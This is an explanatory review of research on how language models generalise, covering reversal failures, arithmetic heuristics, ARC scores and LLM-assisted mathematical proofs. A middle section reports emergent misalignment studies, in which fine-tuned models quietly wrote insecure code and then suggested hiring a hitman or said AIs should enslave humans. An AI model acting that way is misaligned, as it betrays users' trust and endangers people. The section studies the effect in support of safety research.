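The researchers also found concept vectors, which come from different heads and are much more similar across formats. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, and added a vector for "opposite of". For the word "salty", a function vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French questions made a French word more likely instead, and one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively.

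So these models have a fairly abstract representation of oppositeness that can control their answers. But when they learn a task from examples in a prompt, they seem to rely mainly on a representation tied to the format.

Comparisons across subjects also give mixed results. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) examined tasks in which a belief, a photograph or a value in computer code could differ from the current state of things. On photograph tasks, changing the model's activity in a direction learned from belief tasks had 68% as much effect as changing it in a direction learned from photograph tasks. On code tasks, the belief direction had 36% as much effect as a direction learned from code tasks. This suggests that the tasks share only part of a mechanism.

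*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found less sharing across subjects. Some information about which categories contain which others could be read in the same way across subjects, but interventions learned in one subject often failed in another. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found no abstract representation of "previous" and "next" in the models it examined, and linked this to the models' difficulty with letter puzzles.

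### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models do arithmetic when they have to answer immediately. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

When Llama 3 8B is given 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, but only 158 fits all three. Together the neurons make 158 the most likely output, although no single neuron calculates it.

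Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for most of the model's success. They could assign 91% of these neurons to recognisable types of heuristic. Switching off the neurons for one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic should help, and by less on other problems.

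This evidence is limited because these models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. The usual school method requires separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit may learn something closer to it. Haiku's method for 36 + 59 also combines a rough estimate with a rule for the last digit, so the two accounts largely agree, though Lindsey and colleagues emphasise how widely Haiku reuses its rules and Nikankin and colleagues emphasise how narrow each rule is.

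### Can narrow rules be general?

Haiku's rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 covers only one pair of digits, but it works in citations and tables as well as in sums. The school method of addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but it handles numbers of any length because it repeats the same steps for each column. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is no help with a 20-digit number. A model can therefore reuse a set of heuristics across domains without having a rule that works for all numbers.

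How widely models reuse their heuristics depends on the formats compared. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats, and removing it severely damaged performance in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

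That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the copied activity came from the same problem, at a point where the researchers could already read the answer from the network. They may have transferred only the answer. The experiment shows that the network uses the same neurons to produce answers in different formats, but not that the whole calculation is shared. Only 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though for addition it was 54%.

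De Varda and colleagues found much less sharing when they wrote the numbers as words. They tested 13 models on addition and subtraction, giving each model one worked example. They then identified the 1% of units that mattered most for each format, which they call its circuit:

| Format | Median accuracy | Units shared with the circuit for numerals, as a share of units in either |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
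| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Models with more overlap between the English and numeral circuits also tended to do better in English. A model almost always failed a problem if it made little use of the numeral circuit, but using the circuit did not guarantee success. De Varda and colleagues therefore think researchers can use internal evidence to predict failure more confidently than success. They may have found less sharing than Naganna and colleagues partly because they included wrong answers, while Naganna and colleagues identified the shared neurons from correct ones.

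### What carries over to current models

None of these studies examined the internals of a leading model of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, and most of the open models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

A shared representation in an older model refutes the claim that LLMs can learn only local tricks, but it doesn't show that a particular newer model has the same representation, or that models share more as they grow. Haiku shared more between languages than a smaller model did, but Boguraev and colleagues found no significant overall effect of size among their four small models. Opiełka and colleagues even found that function vectors carried more information about the prompt's language in larger models.

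Findings of failure carry over less well to reasoning models. De Varda and colleagues tested models that had not been fine-tuned and had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can first rewrite "two hundred and twenty-six" as 226, then subtract one column at a time or run a program. It still needs some internal mechanism for each step, which could be a concept shared across domains or a trick that works only in one. For most commercial models, only the developer has the access needed to find out.

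## Whether a learned fact or habit carries over to other questions

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a model could do a familiar kind of task with new inputs. Another question is whether a model can draw conclusions from what it learned in training. Someone who learns that the library closes at six can say so however the question is worded, and also knows not to go at seven. LLMs usually handle new wording well. How well they draw conclusions depends on the conclusion and on whether the fact is in their weights or in the prompt.

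### Tom Cruise's mother

In 2023, GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of failure its name. A model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

Researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked it to name the parent's child. It did so for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. These figures are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

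For a cleaner test, Berglund and colleagues used fictitious celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. When a question followed the trained order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1% on one set of facts and 0.0% on the other. On reversed questions, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

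Other facts in the training set appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences are reversible. This didn't help, and neither did larger models or more data. Yet the same models could usually reverse a fact if the prompt contained it.

### Why left-to-right training has this effect

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the effect with a very simple model, building on a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues. The model has a score Y(t, s) for each pair of tokens, which measures how strongly seeing s supports t as the next token. The probability of t after s is:

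p(t | s) = exp(Y(t, s)) / Σᵤ exp(Y(u, s))

Suppose that there are 50,000 tokens and all scores start at zero, so every next token has a probability of 1/50,000. The model then trains on the text "Cruise Pfeiffer", with each name as a single token. Its loss is −ln p(Pfeiffer | Cruise), and the slope of the loss differs for three kinds of score:

- For Y(Pfeiffer, Cruise), the slope is −(1 − p(Pfeiffer | Cruise)), so training raises this score.
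- For Y(u, Cruise), where u is any other token, it is p(u | Cruise), so training lowers these scores.
- For Y(u, Pfeiffer), where u is any token, it is zero, so training leaves these scores alone.

With enough training, the probability of "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" approaches 1, but the probability of "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer" stays at 1/50,000 because the scores that determine it never affect the loss.

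The proof doesn't apply directly to a real LLM, which has many layers and weights that each contribute to many predictions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens, however. Training on a sentence about Cruise may add information about Pfeiffer to the model's representation of Cruise, but the loss doesn't reward adding information about Cruise to the representation of Pfeiffer.

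Models that learn by filling in hidden words sometimes have to predict "Cruise" from "Pfeiffer", even when "Cruise" comes first in the text. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on facts about parents and children stated in one order, and it got 44% to 48% of the reversed questions right. Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent left-to-right model designed for reasoning, scored between 81% and 100% in the trained order across several datasets, but at most 3% in reverse. However, answers were limited to 32 tokens, so it had no room to reason at length.

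*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) observes that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because a few facts come up constantly while most come up rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is now a poor test, because so many papers about the reversal curse mention her that the fact is no longer rare.

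A good learner should not reverse every sentence. "Every dog is a mammal" doesn't imply that every mammal is a dog, and "Ruth is Anna's mother" doesn't imply that Anna is Ruth's only child. A model that swapped the two ends of every sentence would pass many reversal tests but also draw many false conclusions. Jeon and colleagues therefore define the reversal curse in terms of a valid inverse relation, such as "is a child of" for "is the mother of".

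### Knowing the relation but missing the answer

A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it doesn't know how "father" and "son" are related, or because the question starts with B while the fact it learned starts with A. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. Every child in these families is a son, so "B is the son of A" always follows.

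After a model had trained on "A is the father of B", they could ask two questions:

- "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the names come in the trained order.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation, but the names come in the reverse order.

The models could get over 95% of questions like the first right, but they did far worse on questions in the reverse order. If they had failed because they didn't know the inverse relation, the first kind would have been harder. They also failed on reversed questions about symmetric relations, such as friendship, about as often as on those about fathers and sons. Symmetric relations use the same word in both directions, so word order explains the failures better. For facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders in training, the gap between the two orders almost vanished.

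These models therefore did draw a conclusion from what they had learned, since no training sentence stated who A's son was, but they couldn't find the fact when starting from B. Zhu and colleagues used only simple relations and a few fixed sentence patterns, and they didn't test whether word order explains reversal failures in pretrained models.

### One fact or two

If training in both directions fixes the behaviour, the model may have learned one fact that it can use in either direction, or it may have stored two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked for evidence of either in models trained to fill in hidden words. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, one type of model answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and another answered 45.0%. But both scored 0% if training never hid the entity that the reversed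 question asked for. The models evidently needed practice at predicting that entity, and seeing it in the full sentence wasn't enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just before they answered. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In one of the two types of model, a simple classifier given the difference in activity between two facts couldn't tell whether they were reverses of each other or unrelated. The researchers conclude that the models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

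The evidence from practice is stronger than the evidence from distance. A model's activity should differ depending on whether it is about to say "Pfeiffer" or "Cruise", even if both answers come from one stored fact. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifier looked only for linear patterns.

A remedy proposed by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, suggests that a left-to-right model can do more than store each direction separately. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. Besides stating that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, the training data included two kinds of question that seem to say nothing:

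- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob"

The model then got about half of the questions like "The wife of Bob is?" right, compared with almost none after training on the husbands alone. No training example put Bob and his wife in that order. To answer, the model had to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as the same person and infer the answer from facts in its weights.

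The remedy is fragile, though. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when names were three tokens long. It also varied from 12% to 55% depending on a training setting that penalises large weights. Replacing the question about Alice's husband with the plainer "The name of Alice is?" didn't work at all. The models also learned a shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife was Bob.

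### The same fact in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. When tested on facts about the invented celebrities, the model could reverse nearly every fact in the prompt but almost none that it had learned by fine-tuning.

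The second result is worse than guessing, which would score about 25% because the model was choosing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model preferred names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever the question. So the score of nearly zero partly reflects this habit, not just a failure to make the inference.

Putting the training documents in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. In one, which used nonsense words for a whole system of categories, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts made these possible. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. When the only fact the documents gave about a category was which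 larger category it belonged to, putting them all in the prompt hardly helped either.

The same sentence is more useful in a prompt than in training data because the model processes it together with the question. If a prompt contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and then a question about Pfeiffer, attention can match the two mentions of Pfeiffer and pick up the name nearby, whether it comes before or after. A fact in the weights has to be retrieved first, and training may have tied it to only one cue. People have a milder version of this problem, since it is much easier to say which letter follows "q" than which precedes it.

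Lampinen and colleagues used a model's ability to reason from documents in its prompt to improve its weaker ability to reason from documents it was fine-tuned on. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved the fine-tuned model's answers, and in many cases it did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. The added inferences only made explicit what the documents implied and brought in no outside information.

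### Which one is the model's ability?

Reversing a fact given in the prompt is evidence of a general ability, even though the prompt supplies the information needed to answer. The prompt doesn't contain a rule for reversing statements about mothers. The model learned that rule in training and applies it to people it has never read about. Failing to reverse a fact from memory after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of a mother.

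The failure from memory matters because it limits what a model can do with the many facts it has stored. A model can't put a fact in its own prompt, or search for it, if nothing in the question triggers its recall. Jeon and colleagues make the same point about reasoning at length, which helps a model use evidence it has but doesn't guarantee that the model will find that evidence.

One of the two abilities can improve while the other gets worse. When trained on 2,000 invented families, Zhu and colleagues' models could infer missing facts about people in those families, provided the names came in the same order as in training, but they scored nearly zero on new people introduced in the prompt. As the number of families grew, accuracy on new people rose to about 85%, while accuracy on people from training fell below 5%, apparently because there were too many names to remember. Some of the questions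 about new people may have been solvable by matching words. Still, it seems best to report both abilities and say which one a claim is about.

### City 50337

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that no training example states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from places with meaningless names to known cities. One training example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just name a nearby one.

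One of the five hidden cities, City 50337, was Paris. The fine-tuned models named the hidden cities correctly 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also often pick a food typical of each city from a list.

In another task, after training on inputs and outputs of simple functions, the models could often write the function as a line of Python. They could also work backwards from an output to an input, although training had always shown the input first. Treutlein and colleagues think the models avoided the reversal curse here because they could already invert such functions.

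Fine-tuning worked better here than putting the examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to identify the hidden cities from up to 200 examples in its prompt, but it wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning, and the researchers had chosen tasks to show what fine-tuning can do. The ability was also unreliable. When the training examples mixed two functions without naming them, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did badly.

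This case probably differs from the Tom Cruise one because linking "City 50337" to Paris reduces the training loss. The link improves a model's predictions of thousands of distances, so training strengthens it. Being able to name Pfeiffer's son doesn't help a model predict the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". If this is right, models tend to learn an unstated fact when it helps to explain the training examples, and often don't learn other consequences of those examples, however obvious they are.

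### From insecure code to advice about husbands

Like facts, habits can carry over to other questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues report fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that it didn't mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

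It also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, a fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, one replied that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with what its developers intended. None were misaligned before fine-tuning. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers selected the questions, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

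Three comparisons help to explain it:

- Models fine-tuned in a similar way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

The last comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical. What the models learned evidently depended both on the code and on whether giving it was helpful, as it is to a teacher who wants flawed code, or a betrayal, as it is when the flaws are hidden from someone who trusts you.

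Researchers have since found the effect with other training data, such as bad medical advice. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models only on lists of numbers, many with bad associations, such as 666. These models misbehaved most when the researchers phrased their questions in the format of the training data. Models trained on insecure code also misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of code.

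### A character strengthened or a restraint removed

Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters. On this view, fine-tuning strengthens a general trait, such as a malicious character, because that makes all the insecure answers more likely at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a similar explanation, based on internal features that represent a persona. It also reports that a version of the reasoning model o3-mini produced misaligned reasoning and answers after reinforcement learning rewarded it for insecure code, so the effect doesn't depend on imitating examples.

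Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier training that made the model helpful and harmless, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The assistant gave a low probability to a reply about wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the other two gave it much higher probabilities that were very similar to each other.

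That similarity fits erosion, but two other results count against simple erosion. A model that had lost its restraints should comply with harmful requests, yet the insecure models typically still refused them. Betley and colleagues also trained the pretrained Qwen model, which had no such restraints to lose. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. They had to embed the questions in the code of a web application, because the model otherwise answered everything with code, so this test stayed close to the training format. The result still shows that insecure code can produce the effect without earlier safety training.

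Some of Giordani's own results also fit the first reading. Giordani calculated how training on each example would change the assistant's weights, and found that identical code pushed them in different directions depending on whether the request had an educational purpose. Giordani calls these directions opposing, but subtracted an average first. If that average covered both groups, the subtraction alone could produce the opposition, as 3 and 5 become −1 and +1 after subtracting 4. Giordani also found a dimension of internal activity that both insecure code and other harmful answers activate. If safety training pushes a model one way along this dimension and training on insecure code pushes it back, the two readings may describe the same change.

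The two readings differ in what they imply about applying concepts across domains. If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, the model has applied something it learned from code to questions about marriage and politics. If fine-tuning only removes a restraint, the harmful answers themselves may come from patterns in the pretraining text. Even then, the restraint was probably general rather than a separate rule for each topic, since a few thousand programming examples weakened it in conversations about marriage. The evidence favours the first reading, although the character appears more readily when a question resembles the training data.

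## Solving new problems and learning as people do

Training GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations, but the model had already been through a vast amount of pretraining. Anyone comparing models with people has to decide whether to count that earlier training. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks it matters more than the final score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a single task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence.

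### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Leaving out the weights and averages that combine many tasks, his formula is roughly:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The generalisation difficulty is the share of the full solution that the shortest program for solving the practice cases does not contain. It is zero if that program also solves the test cases.

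Suppose that Ada and Ben both get 90% on sums in base eight, with a difficulty of 0.6 for each of them. Ada had 20 units of practice, and Ben had 1,100. If both started with 100 units of relevant knowledge, Ada's efficiency is 0.6/120, or 0.005, and Ben's is 0.6/1,200, or 0.0005, so Ada learned ten times as efficiently. But if Ada is a programmer who has used base sixteen for years, she may have started with another 1,080 units of knowledge, in which case she was only as efficient as Ben.

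The formula is hard to use because it depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs for a task, which no general procedure can compute. It also requires an account of everything a person or an LLM already knows about the task, and nobody knows how to list that.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

- A system with no generalisation never faces anything uncertain, like a noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position.
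- Local generalisation is coping with new cases of a known task, as when an image classifier recognises new photographs of cats. Statistical generalisation belongs here.
- Broad generalisation is coping with a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation is coping with entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought only living things could do this.

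He adds that a situation should be new to both the system and its developers, because developers who expect a situation can build in the solution.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality rather than efficiency. They define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, however the model acquired that ability. They compared models' scores on ARC with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not reliably have higher LMArena ratings. This is a good reason not to choose a model for office work by its ARC score. But it doesn't count against Chollet's definition, which concerns how quickly a model would learn a new task rather than how well it does existing ones.

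### ARC-AGI scores

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles with his definition in mind. They require only knowledge that nearly everyone acquires early in life, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with the number people need.

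The 2025 score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues. The first results for the games come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation later verified the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
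| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 support Chollet's view that skill at one task can reveal little about how well a system handles another. People could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but leading models scored under 1%. In *PotARCin*, models from about the same time solved 84% to 89% of the original ARC puzzles. Being good at the puzzles evidently did not make models good at the games. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because the games' score penalises wasted moves.

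The later scores are harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some games private for official testing, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But shash42 argues that developers can now train for a test knowing only its description, because they can pay for targeted data or get LLMs to transform existing data. Someone who knows that ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with hidden rules could produce thousands of similar games. A model trained on them would still have to work out the rules of each new game, which is a real ability. But Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience, and outsiders can't see how much practice a model has had. The rise from under 1% to 79% therefore doesn't show how efficiently the models learned, or how well they would do on a very different test.

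Astra's perfect score is hard to interpret because it came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If the adaptation only helped the model keep track of earlier moves, which has little to do with learning new games, then 100% is the better measure of what Astra can do. If it included advice on how to explore an unfamiliar game, the people who wrote the advice did some of the generalising. Either way, the score reflects both the model and the setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and Fable scored higher than Astra on it.

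### Two programming students

Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why they did so well on hard tests but had so little economic impact. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies choose tasks for reinforcement learning with popular tests in mind, perhaps inadvertently. If what a model learns from those tasks doesn't help much with others, its test scores will make it look more capable than it is.

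Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

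This is Chollet's comparison of equal scores reached with unequal experience. Patel asked what the other student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered only that some people have "it", a quality he had seen in a fellow student at university. His answer leaves out the student's prior knowledge, which could change the result, as it did for Ada.

Sutskever also said that a 15-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and avoids mistakes that models make. He gave no figures, but someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 110 million words in 15 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as much text. Children also learn from what they see and touch, so counting words overstates the difference. But people born blind learn to talk and reason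 well without sight, so visual data is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Sutskever accepts that evolution did some of the learning for us in vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but relies on eyesight that evolution has greatly improved. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. People learn those well too, so he concludes that we may simply have a better way of learning.

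That conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is incomplete, because algebra, though recent, draws on memory, language and a sense of space, which are much older. shash42 thinks that how well people generalise depends on how long evolution optimised them for an environment. On this view, we cope extremely well with changes in our physical surroundings, and we regard new mathematics as the pinnacle of intelligence because evolution did so little to prepare us for it. Generalisation is then a matter of how far a person or model can correctly extrapolate from what they have seen, which is a matter of degree.

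The reply from evolution doesn't show that people start with as much information as a model gets from its training. Whatever people inherit biologically has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is about 750 megabytes for the entire body, while the text used to train Llama 3 would fill tens of terabytes. Even so, evolution may well explain why people learn efficiently, since a small amount of well-chosen information can save a great deal of practice.

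Sutskever offered a partial explanation of the difference. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it receives a score for the result, whereas a learner driver can sense straight away that a turn went badly. In machine learning, a value function estimates how well things are going. Sutskever expects value functions to help models learn faster, but thinks models could eventually learn the same things without them.

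Results since November 2025 rule out the strongest reading of Sutskever's claim, that models can do well only on kinds of problem that people have already solved. They provide less evidence about how efficiently models learn, because models may have needed enormous amounts of practice to reach their high scores in 2026. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving people and models the same new skill to learn, with the same practice, and then testing both in settings the practice did not cover.

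### Proofs that nobody had written

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) could not point to any LLM discovery comparable to August Kekulé's insight that the benzene molecule is a ring. In mathematics, that changed within a year. The journalist Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture, announced in May 2026, as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

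The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, nearly every point has four others at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, nearly every point has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5², and there are about 6n pairs. Other grids give even more pairs. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids, and that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+ε). OpenAI's model disproved this, so for some fixed ε > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

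In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies a limit on the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are below a given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

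A model can't recall a proof that does not exist. Williams reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the draft takes a different approach and is far from ready by Masullo's own account. Claude could have learned from its training text that mathematicians widely believed the hypothesis and that it was probably true, but this would not have given it a proof. For the unit distance conjecture, repeating the established guess would have given the wrong answer.

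A developer could also try many famous problems and announce only the successes. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people could reasonably ask whether earlier AI results were on problems that happened to be easy for AI. That possibility is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

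These proofs show a model reasoning correctly about a question far beyond any answer in its training data, which is much more than statistical generalisation. This also requires at least an unseen combination of familiar parts, and the Riemann proof appears to be a very ambitious one. Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, said in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new type of mathematics. The proof therefore more likely relies on a new connection.

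The passages by Alpöge that Mowshowitz quotes support this. The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for a related version of the hypothesis, which concerns objects called function fields. That argument uses a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude found a substitute. This is a good example of applying an idea across areas of mathematics, because they took a method from one setting and replaced the part that didn't work in the other.

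Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields of mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. The measurement is crude because it relies on the names of files and results to assign steps to fields. A proof that includes much of its own background material could also appear broader than one that relies on an existing library. Zador also warns that he is not a mathematician.

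### Search, checking and guidance

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means finding a path through the possible arguments. But a blind search would be hopeless, because with ten plausible options at each step, an argument of only 100 steps would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Even if Claude searched on an enormous scale, it still needed to generalise, because it must have had some way to recognise promising ideas in mathematics that nobody had written down.

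Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the proof without errors.
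- Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that all 175,187 parts of the library compiled and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

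Checking the proof establishes that it is correct, whatever produced it. Checking can also help a model find a proof. Occasional slips would ruin most long arguments, as they do long sums, but a model can recover if a checker rejects each wrong step so it can try again. To the extent that Alpöge and Claude worked this way, the proof shows what a model can do with a checker. Such a model may be much less reliable where nothing can check its work.

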